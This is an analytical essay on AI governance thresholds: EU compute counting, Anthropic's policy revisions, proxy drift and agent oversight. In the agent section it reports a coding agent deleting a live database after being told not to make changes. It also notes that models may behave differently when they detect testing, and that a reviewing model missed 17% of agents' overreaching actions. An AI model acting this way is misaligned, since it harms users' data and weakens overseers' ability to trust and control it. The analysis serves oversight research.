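| A parent model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, by distillation | 9.7 × 10^24 | No | 3.97 × 10^25 |

A model trained on synthetic data can be identical whether that data is public or private. The Commission excludes public synthetic data from the compute count because developers may not recognise it. That makes sense for data published by others, but a developer knows which data it generated itself and how much computation that took. Publishing the data would still have a drawback for the developer, since competitors could use it too.

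The exclusion for parent models has a better justification. If the parent's 3 × 10^25 FLOP counted, every student would exceed the threshold, even a tiny one that runs on a phone. Many developers also distil models that others trained, and may not know how much computation that training took. But the exclusion also means that a capable student can have a low total. In the specialist's case, notification depends on the technique used. The developer must notify the Commission if it merges the specialist's parameters into the model, but not if it trains the model on the specialist's outputs.

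Developers can make any of these choices for reasons unrelated to the law. They distil models because small ones are cheaper to run, and keep data private because it gives them an advantage. The clearest sign of avoidance would be a choice that made the model worse or more expensive, with no apparent benefit except a lower total.

### The margin for error

Because the Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, a provider can report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that really took

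1.3 × 8 × 10^24 = 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP.

The same is possible for any estimate above about 7.7 × 10^24, which is 10^25 divided by 1.3.

If providers' errors were random, some would notify unnecessarily and others would fail to notify when they should. But the errors are not random if providers choose their method after seeing the results. Suppose the hardware method gives 1.04 × 10^25 and the parameter method gives 8 × 10^24. A provider that can defend either figure has an incentive to choose the lower one, which would let it avoid notifying.

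Officials would struggle to prove bias from one report. They would have better evidence if a provider switched from the hardware method to the parameter method between models, each time using the one that kept the total below the threshold.

### How Anthropic rewrote its policy

Whoever writes a rule can also move the line openly. The Commission raised its indicator for general-purpose models from 10^22 FLOP in the draft to 10^23 in the final version, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Developers can't change that figure, but they write their own capability thresholds and can revise them. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy, with a log of the changes.

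| Effective date | Version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | 1.0 | Linked levels of ability to required safeguards, with a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready |
| 15 October 2024 | 2.0 | Added an AI research threshold; made the ability to replicate autonomously a reason for more tests instead of an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards |
| 31 March 2025 | 2.1 | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes; split the AI research threshold in two; dropped a promise to define tests for each safety level one level ahead |
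| 14 May 2025 | 2.2 | Narrowed the list of attackers that its ASL-3 security must stop |
| 24 February 2026 | 3.0 | Dropped the promise to pause; introduced Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals |
| 2 April 2026 | 3.1 | Clarified that the AI research threshold concerns the pace of progress, not researchers' productivity |
| 29 April 2026 | 3.2 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
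| 26 May 2026 | 3.3 | Rewrote the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
| 8 July 2026 | 3.4 | Made the AI research threshold harder to meet; let Anthropic show the full Risk Report to fewer employees |

Anthropic loosened some rules and made several others stricter, for example by adding thresholds in 2024 and 2025 and giving the trust more power in 2026. It said it downgraded the replication threshold because the ability, at the level first described, did not call for ASL-3 safeguards. A developer that writes thresholds for abilities nobody has yet seen will get some of them wrong.

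The May 2025 change is harder to judge. The ASL-3 security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a capable government. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections.

Anthropic called this a minor revision. It argued that the biological danger came from many people using a model without safeguards, which was more likely to result from a trick that defeated the safeguards than from theft. It added that few employees would be able to steal a model. The argument is weaker if the thief publishes the model, since many people could then use it without safeguards. Still, even under the narrower standard, the release came with much stronger protections than Anthropic's earlier models had.

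The February 2026 rewrite changed far more. It dropped the lower of the two AI research thresholds, which covered a model able to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had struggled to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached that threshold. The new policy kept one closer to the higher threshold, for a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.

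Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, on the Centre for the Governance of AI's blog, that Anthropic has dropped its promise to produce a written case, above the old lower threshold, explaining how it had reduced the risks. The new policy also turned security against theft by hostile states into a recommendation for the whole industry. It removed, without explanation, radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations.

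Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Second, the political climate in the United States had turned against regulation. Third, Anthropic might be unable to meet the highest requirements without help from governments and other companies. It cited a RAND report's finding that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

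Anthropic also explained that it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. That would have been a less visible form of repricing, because the promise would have required less under the same wording.

### Two definitions that changed in 2026

The later 2026 revisions are shorter, but two of them changed what counts as crossing a threshold. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a model crossed the threshold for novel weapons if it could significantly help moderately resourced teams of experts cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Since May, the model must be able to stand in for scarce human experts, but the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19.

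The new wording covers smaller catastrophes but requires a more capable model, so the change broadens the threshold in one way and narrows it in another. In August, Anthropic placed its models below the new threshold even though they might significantly help attackers. Under the April wording, significant help would have been enough to cross the threshold if it applied to the most extreme weapons.

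The July change to the AI research threshold clearly made it harder to cross. Let *r* be the pace of progress that Anthropic observes or expects, *b* the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and *h* the fastest pace it sustained before AI gave such help. In April the policy required

*r* ≥ 2*b*,

and since July it has required *r* to be at least twice the larger of *b* and *h*.

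Suppose progress without AI would have slowed to 70% of the earlier record, while the actual pace is 150% of it. That is 2.1 times the pace Anthropic would expect without AI, which satisfies the April condition, but only 1.5 times the earlier record, which doesn't satisfy the July one. The July version also requires that the trend seem likely to lead to greater acceleration, whereas the April version required only that it "could".

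Anthropic changed the wording because it wanted to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, which a constant pace would not indicate. This is a reasonable account of the threshold's purpose. But the old wording would have caught a different danger, in which AI does most of the research and staff no longer fully understand it, while the overall pace stays steady because the problems get harder.

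The stricter test kept Anthropic below the threshold for only four months, until its November announcement.

### Clauses about competitors

A policy can also let a developer relax its safeguards because of what other companies do. The first version of Anthropic's policy allowed this only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened the exception to cover cases where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. This exception was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise to pause as unconditional.

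OpenAI's April 2025 framework included a similar clause in its main text. The company would have to announce any change, confirm that the risks had shifted, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The same revision removed persuasion from the dangerous abilities that the framework tracks. OpenAI planned to address it through other policies, such as its rules on political campaigning.

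Google DeepMind added its own condition to its safety framework in February 2025. It said that its safeguards would protect society only if all relevant companies had similar ones, and that whether it adopted them might depend on what those companies did. In September 2025 it made other parts of the framework stricter, adding a threshold for harmful manipulation and extending its safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models.

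Each clause is reasonable if a careful company would otherwise fall behind a careless one, but together the clauses could let one careless company weaken everyone's safeguards. If company A may relax its safeguards when B does, and B may when C does, then C's decision affects all three. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the other developer would slow this, and its promise to announce any change would let outsiders see it happening.

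Anthropic's current policy also has a clause that works in the opposite direction. If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but does not promise to delay a model while doing so.

### The dispute over the promise to pause

Williams and Freund initially disliked the February rewrite because they thought dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also thought a pause would have shown governments and competitors that the company took the danger seriously. They doubted that a report describing high risks would have the same effect if it also justified going ahead.

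Other critics complained that Anthropic had let people believe its original promise was binding, and some argued that the promise had been stronger than Anthropic later suggested. Williams and Freund understand why this cost Anthropic trust. They also worry that some of the 11 other companies with similar policies will weaken their own without becoming more transparent in return.

They nevertheless came to see the rewrite more positively. They describe three options Anthropic would have had if it could not prepare adequate safeguards in time. It could pause and fall behind. It could use the exception for competitors, which would tempt it to exaggerate how little its own models added to the risk, or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about the risks. They prefer the third option because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to leave commitments in place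 that the company won't follow.

The strength of this argument depends on how likely Anthropic was to keep its promise. If it would never have paused, the promise falsely reassured the public. But even a modest chance of a pause could have encouraged staff to prepare safeguards early. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one of the original goals was to make developers work urgently on reducing risks. Anthropic believes the policy did this for its biology filters, which it built to meet the ASL-3 standard.

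Williams and Freund report that Anthropic also argued that its old policy created a bad incentive. The company had a reason not to admit crossing a higher threshold, because it might then have to adopt very expensive safeguards or even pause. This is another notch, but here the company can stay below the line by interpreting its evidence generously, without changing the model.

The November announcement fits this argument, because Anthropic declared that it had met a threshold that no longer obliged it to stop. But one case is weak evidence, and Anthropic had other reasons to be frank. METR had published its review five days earlier, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

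Later that month, Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models anyway so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Chief executive Dario Amodei announced the pause in an essay on 30 November. Williams and Freund had thought a pause was unlikely even under the old promise.

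Anthropic paused general release even though it had dropped its promise to pause. But it can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, while the old policy required adequate safeguards before a pause could end. The old promise was also broader, because it covered training as well.

### Telling correction from avoidance

A developer may make the same edit to fix a badly written threshold or to escape a good one. To judge which, outsiders can look at when the change came, how openly its author announced it, what reasons the author gave, who approved it and how overall protection changed. The table applies these tests to four of the changes.

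| Test | EU indicator, 2025 | Anthropic's security standard, May 2025 | Anthropic's rewrite, February 2026 | AI research threshold, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before the duties began | Eight days before the first model with ASL-3 protections | Two weeks after Anthropic found the lower AI research threshold hard to rule out | One week before the cut-off date for the next Risk Report |
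| Notice | Public consultation on a draft | Log entry calling the change minor | Public article explaining the change | Log entry, and a section in the August Risk Report |
| Main reason | The draft would have covered models built only for research | Theft by insiders adds little to the risk | Thresholds were ambiguous, and one company can't meet the highest requirements alone | A steady pace is not a sign of self-improvement |
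| Approval | The Commission | Anthropic's board | Anthropic's board | Anthropic's board |
| Protection | Fewer models need documentation | Narrower security promise, but stronger safeguards than before | Existing safeguards stay; promises about future ones are weaker | Harder to cross, but Anthropic announced in November that it had met it |

A threshold change made shortly before a release warrants scrutiny, but the timing alone doesn't prove that the developer was avoiding the threshold. Developers learn most about a threshold's flaws when a model comes close to it, so honest corrections will often come at suspicious moments. One useful test is whether the developer's reason for the change was new. Anthropic learned that its biology thresholds were ambiguous only by testing models against them. But it could have argued at any time since 2023 that few employees were able to steal a model,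 so this argument doesn't explain why the change came eight days before the release.

Anthropic announces its changes more fully than the law requires, and readers can use the log to compare versions word for word. But the company normally publishes a new version only when it takes effect or shortly before, so critics can object to a change but, unlike respondents to the Commission's consultation, have little chance to influence it.

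Approval is the weakest point in all of Anthropic's changes because nobody outside the company has to agree to them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose the changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, which has some influence because it elects a majority of the board. By contrast, the European Parliament or the Council could block the Commission from changing the 10^25 threshold by delegated act.

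Changing a threshold through good procedure can still weaken protection. The United States raised its threshold for merger notifications through an open vote in Congress, and Wollmann found that investigations of the newly exempt deals still fell to almost zero. The effect on protection therefore needs a separate check, such as applying the old rule to models that came after the change.

Any pace that meets the July condition also meets the April one, so if the July models had plausibly crossed the new threshold, as METR concluded, they had plausibly crossed the old one too. The threshold that Anthropic dropped in February would probably also apply by now, since the company has released more capable models than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic would then have had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks from those models. Its Risk Reports contain some of the same analysis, but under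 the current policy Anthropic can conclude in them that the risk is high and still justify going ahead.

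## Proxy drift: the measure stops tracking the risk

Anthropic's change log shows what the company rewrote and when. Proxy drift leaves no such record, because the danger associated with a given count rises or falls without anyone editing anything.

### Two opposite errors of a fixed compute line

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is over the EU's threshold of 10^25. Its o4-mini came out two years later and is much better at mathematics and programming, but Epoch AI thinks it is probably under the threshold because it is a small model.

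A fixed compute threshold therefore goes wrong in two ways. More models cross it every year, including some far behind the best. Developers also learn to reach any given level of ability with less compute, so models with that ability begin to appear below the threshold.

The first error arises because the largest training runs have grown. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has increased about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 50 times the EU threshold. At fivefold growth, a 50-fold increase takes about two and a half years, so a model that just crossed the threshold when Grok 4 came out in mid-2025 had used about as much compute as the leading models of early 2023.

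The second error comes from efficiency. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every *h* months, then after *t* months it has fallen from C to

C × 2^(−*t*/*h*).

If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, a capability that took 10^25 operations will take 1.25 × 10^24 after two years, or three halvings, which is an eighth of the threshold.

The eight-month figure comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 analysis of 231 models. The figure's 95% interval runs from 5 to 14 months, so the result after two years could range from 3.6 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^24. The data mostly cover pre-training and end in 2023, before developers began putting much more effort into later stages of training.

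### Newer estimates of the rate

Later estimates vary even more. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho reviewed estimates of how much the compute needed for a given ability falls each year. They ranged from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 300. Ho's best guess was about 10, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, put the rate at 16 to 60 times a year. It used models from 2023 to 2025 and included improvements made after pre-training. The newest measurement is much lower. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a response to Ho's article, found gains of about 1.6 times a year when training data and model size stay fixed.

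The table applies each rate to the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The last column shows how long until a developer could match a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, like Grok 4, while staying under the threshold.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Ability that took 10^25 FLOP needs, two years later | Time until the ability of a 5 × 10^26 run fits under 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | 1.6 times | 3.9 × 10^24 | 8.3 years |
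| Epoch AI, 2024 analysis | 2.8 times | 1.25 × 10^24 | 3.8 years |
| Ho's best guess | 10 times | 10^23 | 1.7 years |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | 3.9 × 10^22 to 2.8 × 10^21 | 1.4 to 1 year |

The estimates differ partly because they include different things. The lowest counts only new algorithms. The others also count improvements in training data, which Ho suspects account for most of the gain. MIRI measured catch-up, meaning how little compute developers need to reach a level that somebody has already reached. Followers can copy published methods and train on the leader's outputs, so they progress faster than the leader did.

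The catch-up rate is the relevant one for a legal threshold, because a model below 10^25 FLOP escapes the presumption of systemic risk whether its developer saved computation with a new algorithm, cleaner data or someone else's model. However, catch-up estimates are the least reliable. Researchers usually fit a line through the few models that reached a given score with the least compute, and Ho notes that this has occasionally produced absurd results, such as an efficiency gain of 30,000 times a year. Developers can also train a model to do well on popular benchmarks without making it equally good at real work, which exaggerates the gain.

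Some gains also depend on scale. In experiments that Ho describes, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less computation than an older design in training runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. A small developer may therefore gain less from a new method than the company that invented it for a very large training run.

Even at the lowest rate in the table, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP can be reached two years later with compute well below the threshold. At Ho's best estimate, it takes only 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the EU starts to treat a model as general-purpose. The required compute is clearly falling, but the rate is too uncertain for a regulator to correct the threshold with a simple annual adjustment.

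### How many models cross the line

Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP had 33 entries in mid-2025. Each base model appears once, however many versions developers build on it. Several entries, such as Inflection-2 and the first Mistral Large, were far behind the leading models by then.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. It extrapolated the total compute used for training, then divided each year's total among models of different sizes in proportions based on past years. The number of models above a fixed threshold grows faster each year because total compute rises and a larger share of models exceeds the threshold.

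The forecast for the end of 2026 was 51 to 119 models, with a median of 77. To reach that median, Epoch's list would have had to gain 44 models in 18 months, or 22 if all the models Epoch was unsure about were above the threshold. That seems plausible, but the list stops in mid-2025, so it can't confirm this.

The median forecast implies about 44 new models a year in 2027 and 2028. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, and a unit that size could not study each model closely. Some older models will be out of use by then, although developers can't withdraw an open model that people have already downloaded.

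A higher threshold would also come to cover many models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. It estimated the size of each year's largest training run from investment, chip prices and the length of runs, then assumed that the training compute of other models would be distributed below that level much as in the past. Its 2030 projections ranged from 61 models if investment levels off to 528 if it booms. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gave a median projection of 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, broadly consistent with Epoch's main projection.

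### Ability that the count leaves out

Inference scaling improves a finished model's answers by using more computation to produce each one. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) distinguishes two ways of doing this. In sequential scaling, the model works through a longer chain of reasoning. In parallel scaling, it makes several separate attempts and picks one, for example by taking the most common answer.

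The effect of parallel attempts is easy to calculate in a simple case. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time on one attempt has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50, with no change in its training compute.

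Repeated attempts help only if someone can recognise the successful one. A program can test in seconds whether a piece of code works, so an attacker looking for a software flaw can quickly discard 49 failures out of 50. A novice with 50 different laboratory procedures can't easily tell which one is right. The computation that the measure leaves out therefore matters more for dangers where success is easy to check, such as software attacks.

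Falling prices make repeated attempts more affordable. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At that rate, a budget that pays for 5 attempts this year would pay for 25 to 50 next year. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would rise from 23% to between 72% and 92%. Hardware is also getting better suited to running agents. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while their computing power grew 2.6-fold.

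Developers also train models to make better use of long reasoning. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, January 2025) warned that the EU threshold might miss reasoning models unless officials read the law's phrase about cumulative computation very broadly. The European Commission's later guidelines cover the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason, but not the reasoning it does for users.

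Caputo expected larger pre-training runs to bring diminishing gains, and for a while that seemed right. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on improving a smaller model after pre-training. Ranking the two by training compute would have put the better model second. But Epoch thought GPT-6 would probably reverse this drop in compute, and Grok 4's very large run suggests that developers have not stopped scaling up. They can now improve a model by scaling up training or by doing more work after pre-training, and the threshold measures only the first.

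Distillation lets a student model gain ability from the compute used to train its teacher. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of its teacher's measured ability with 3% of the training compute. That ratio probably wouldn't hold for a large general model, but if it did, the student of a teacher trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would need only 9 × 10^23, less than a tenth of the EU threshold. The best distilled language models in Pistillo and Villalobos's comparison saved 60% of training compute. Even at that rate, 4 × 10^24 FLOP of training would achieve what otherwise takes 10^25.

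Small distilled models create a second problem. *Beyond Training* points out that some can run on ordinary consumer hardware, where no company sees the queries. If a regulator tried to make up for the uncounted computation by supervising the companies that answer queries, it would miss these models too.

### The dispute over compute thresholds

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argued that governments had never justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number, that improvements after training can change how dangerous a model is, and that researchers are poor at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. She recommended a risk index combining several measures, and a threshold that moves with the models released each year.

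Hooker's best-known evidence is a series of small models that outperform much larger ones. For example, Meta's Llama-3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has about 22 times as many parameters. The comparison slightly overstates her case, because thresholds count operations, not parameters, and developers train small models on more text. Llama-3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train, while Falcon 180B, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, took about 3.8 × 10^24. The weaker model therefore used about 5 times as many operations, which is still a large error for a measure that is supposed to indicate danger.

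Hooker led the research lab at Cohere, a language model developer that repeated her argument in its policy paper *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). Cohere had a commercial interest in the outcome, though it isn't obvious which outcome would have favored it. A developer of fairly small models might benefit from a rule that applies only to the largest ones.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*, the paper on which the Centre for the Governance of AI based its research summary. They agreed that compute is a crude proxy for ability and an even cruder one for risk. But they thought Hooker had overlooked that a threshold is only meant to select models for a closer look.

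This is a good answer for harmless models above the threshold, but dangerous models below it never get the closer look. Heim and Koessler accept that better algorithms gradually weaken the link between a fixed threshold and a given level of risk, and that this could be a reason to lower the threshold.

A stronger defence is that new dangers usually appear first in the largest models, so officials who study those models learn of the dangers before smaller developers can reproduce them. The last column of the table shows how much warning the threshold gives, from about one year to more than eight. The warning may be shorter still when developers release their models openly. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, one that anyone can download, had matched the hacking ability that the leading closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier.

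Early warning does not work for a danger that does not appear first in a very large general model. The protein model ESM3, for example, is a specialised system that did not need a larger general model to come before it.

In 2024, Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count only pre-training compute, partly because later stages usually added about 1% to the total. The Joint Research Centre's *Training Compute Thresholds*, which Heim co-wrote in 2025, recommended counting later training as well. It concluded that the link between pre-training compute and capabilities "has weakened", because models now gain so much from synthetic data, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. It estimated that DeepSeek had used about 20% of the compute for its R1 reasoning model after pre-training.

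The study still described compute as the best measure available before release. It found that total compute predicts a model's average performance over many tasks, but not its performance on any one. This seriously limits compute's usefulness for oversight, because regulators worry most about a few specific abilities.

### Is the EU threshold out of date?

The Joint Research Centre study, which does not represent the Commission's views, recommended raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. It argued that the current threshold would catch too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and that officials should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

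Whether 10^25 is out of date depends on what it is for. Suppose it was right on the day the EU set it. To keep covering the same level of ability, it would have to fall as efficiency improved. To keep the same distance from the largest training runs, it would have to rise as they grew. With a halving every eight months and fivefold annual growth, the two lines after two years would be

10^25 ÷ 8 = 1.25 × 10^24 and 10^25 × 25 = 2.5 × 10^26.

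They differ by a factor of 200, so no single number can do both jobs.

The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which supports using the higher threshold. The 10^25 FLOP threshold no longer singles out those models. Only two of the 25 models with numerical estimates on Epoch's mid-2025 list, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, were above 10^26 FLOP.

But the dangers that most worry the public do not depend on a model's rank. A model that could help a novice make a weapon would be just as dangerous if fifty better models existed. The study acknowledges that such a danger could shrink over time if society builds defences, and that other AI systems may help with them. Better vaccines or better-protected software would be a reason to tolerate an ability that was once alarming, but the spread of that ability to many companies' models would not.

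Raising the threshold would save officials work on outdated models, but it would also increase the number of capable models that nobody has to report. The study relies on the Commission's power of designation to catch exceptions, but that safeguard is unproven.

### When test scores stop measuring danger

A capability score is also a proxy, and what it indicates about risk can change over time, even though capability thresholds are meant to avoid these problems by testing what a model can do.

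A test becomes saturated when most new models get nearly full marks. Suppose one model is slightly better than a graduate student and a later one is better than any living specialist. If both pass all ten tests under the hypothetical biology threshold, their scores are identical. A saturated test can still identify a weak model, but it can't measure how capable a strong one is. Anthropic's quick biology tests had this problem.

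Scores can also be too low if elicitation is poor, meaning that testers don't give a model the instructions, tools, extra training or time it needs to show its full ability. Such scores partly reflect the testers' skill. Heim and Koessler cite research finding that improvements after pre-training can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A developer that tests a model without these improvements could underestimate it by more than the fourfold increase that once required Anthropic to test again.

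Repeated attempts widen the gap. If testers ask each question once, a model that succeeds 5% of the time looks almost harmless, but a user who asks 50 times and can check the answers will usually succeed. Testers need to decide how much time and money a realistic attacker would spend, and that amount buys more each year. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, and may behave differently then than in ordinary use.

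### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on how tests compare with real use comes from a laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026). The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without help from AI models. Both groups could use the internet. Over the summer of 2025, they attempted practical tasks of the kind involved in producing a virus.

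About 5.2% of the group with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55%, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues also analyzed the tasks together and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

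Earlier results for o3 and Claude Opus 4, on virology questions and written attack plans, had been more alarming. Evidently, a model that can produce the right procedure can't necessarily get a beginner to carry it out. Beginners may not know what to ask or notice that something has gone wrong, or they may lack the manual skill to follow good advice.

Developers had meanwhile been more cautious about models from the same period. Anthropic had already put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having reached the "High" level in biology, though it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

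The trial does not show that these decisions were mistaken. Hong and colleagues asked whether AI made a detectable difference to a typical novice, while the developers asked whether they could exclude a dangerous difference. A trial in which so few people finished can't exclude one. The percentages correspond to 4 of 77 people with AI and 5 of 76 without it. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of the two rates, so AI could have reduced the completion rate by four-fifths or almost tripled it. The result is evidence against a fivefold uplift, the level at which Anthropic had expected significant additional risk, but not against a doubling.

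Missing filters could contribute to many deaths, while unnecessary ones annoy some biologists and cost a developer money. A developer can therefore reasonably add protections on evidence that would not convince a scientific journal's reviewers that the danger exists, but it would be less reasonable to cite the same evidence as proof that novices can already build weapons with AI.

Neither finding will stay accurate for long. The trial used models from mid-2025. Newer models are much more capable, and people are getting better at using them. If a model could watch a beginner through a camera and correct mistakes as they happened, the same score on a written test would indicate more danger than it did in 2025.

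### Tests and sudden jumps

Safety margins depend on a model showing signs of a dangerous ability before it fully has it. Early signs are more likely if scores rise steadily, but scores on individual tasks often don't.

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe a common way to predict a task score from a model's loss, its average error in predicting text. Researchers fit an S-shaped curve. In its simplest form, it is

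accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)),

where *x* rises as the loss falls. If *x* goes up in equal steps from −4 to −2, 0 and 2, accuracy goes from 2% to 12%, 50% and 88%. A developer that tested only the first two models would see a weak ability improving slowly. The next two models would each add 38 percentage points, although the underlying improvement was no larger than before.

Some jumps may come from how a test is scored. If a task has ten steps and testers give credit only for completing all of them, a model that improves steadily at each step will seem to acquire the ability all at once. Scoring each step separately would give earlier warning. But a real attack may also need every step to work, so a jump in the total score can reflect an equally sudden increase in danger.

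Hooker concluded in 2024 that researchers could not yet predict specific abilities from scale. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, published in November 2026, Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's higher biology threshold, but he doubted that tests of this kind would reveal a sudden jump in ability in advance. Tests could be accurate for every model so far and still fail to predict a jump, because none of those models would have made it.

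### Free actions and automatic approval

An agent's spending is easy to count exactly, but it is a poor measure of the harm the agent can do. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted a live database after he had told it not to make changes, though he was able to recover the data. No spending cap would have prevented the deletion, because deleting a database costs nothing. A $500 cap would, however, have stopped the same agent from buying a $600 laptop, even though he could have returned it.

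The mismatch between the measure and the risk grows as agents improve. A company might give an agent permission to run commands when it can do little more than start tests and fix typing errors. A year later, a better model with the same permission might be able to reorganise the company's servers. A mistake could then do far more damage, even if the agent costs less to run.

Requiring a person's approval is meant to cover actions whose risk can't be measured in money, but approvals are a proxy for attention. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. It described the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop looking closely at what they approve.

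An approval rate alone can't show how carefully a user reviews requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and a user approves 930. A careful user could have refused all 10 harmful requests and 60 unhelpful ones. A user who refused 70 at random would have stopped, on average, fewer than one harmful request. Both users have an approval rate of 93%. To tell them apart, a company would need to know which requests they refused or how long they spent reading each request.

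Many experienced users stop approving an agent's individual actions. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without their approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking every step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. That may be better supervision than approving everything out of habit, but stepping in after an irreversible action is too late.

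Anthropic's auto mode uses another model to review actions instead of asking the user each time. This avoids the fatigue of reading repeated requests, but in Anthropic's test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the reviewing model missed 17%. That is probably better than a user who approves everything and worse than one who reads each request carefully. An approval count would not show which kind of user the model had replaced.

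## Design rules tested against all three kinds of threshold

Design rules can make a threshold harder to sidestep, but no single rule deals with splitting, repricing and proxy drift together. How well a check works also depends on the number of cases. A company's agents may make 50,000 payments a year, while developers worldwide train only a few dozen very large models, so a check that works well on payments may be useless on training runs.

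### Adding related parts together

An aggregation rule counters splitting directly by adding related parts together before the total is compared with the threshold. Whoever writes the rule must therefore decide which parts are related. The usual criteria are a common controller, a common purpose and closeness in time.

A compute rule that combined the training compute of models with the same controller and purpose would cover two specialised models that a company sells as a single service, even if separate subsidiaries had trained them. A rule based on shared control alone would be too broad, because it would also count a weather model that a third subsidiary trained for its own customers.

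For capability thresholds, the same idea means testing models together if a developer offers them together, and comparing each update with the last fully tested version. For agents' spending limits, it means keeping one running total for all of an owner's agents.

Lawmakers often add an anti-avoidance clause for cases that these links miss. The American merger rules let officials disregard any device that companies use to avoid notifying a deal, and apply the threshold to the substance of the deal. The EU's public procurement directive bars buyers from choosing a valuation method in order to escape the rules, and from dividing a contract with that effect unless they have objective reasons. A similar clause for training compute would stop a provider from picking whichever estimation method keeps its total below 10^25.

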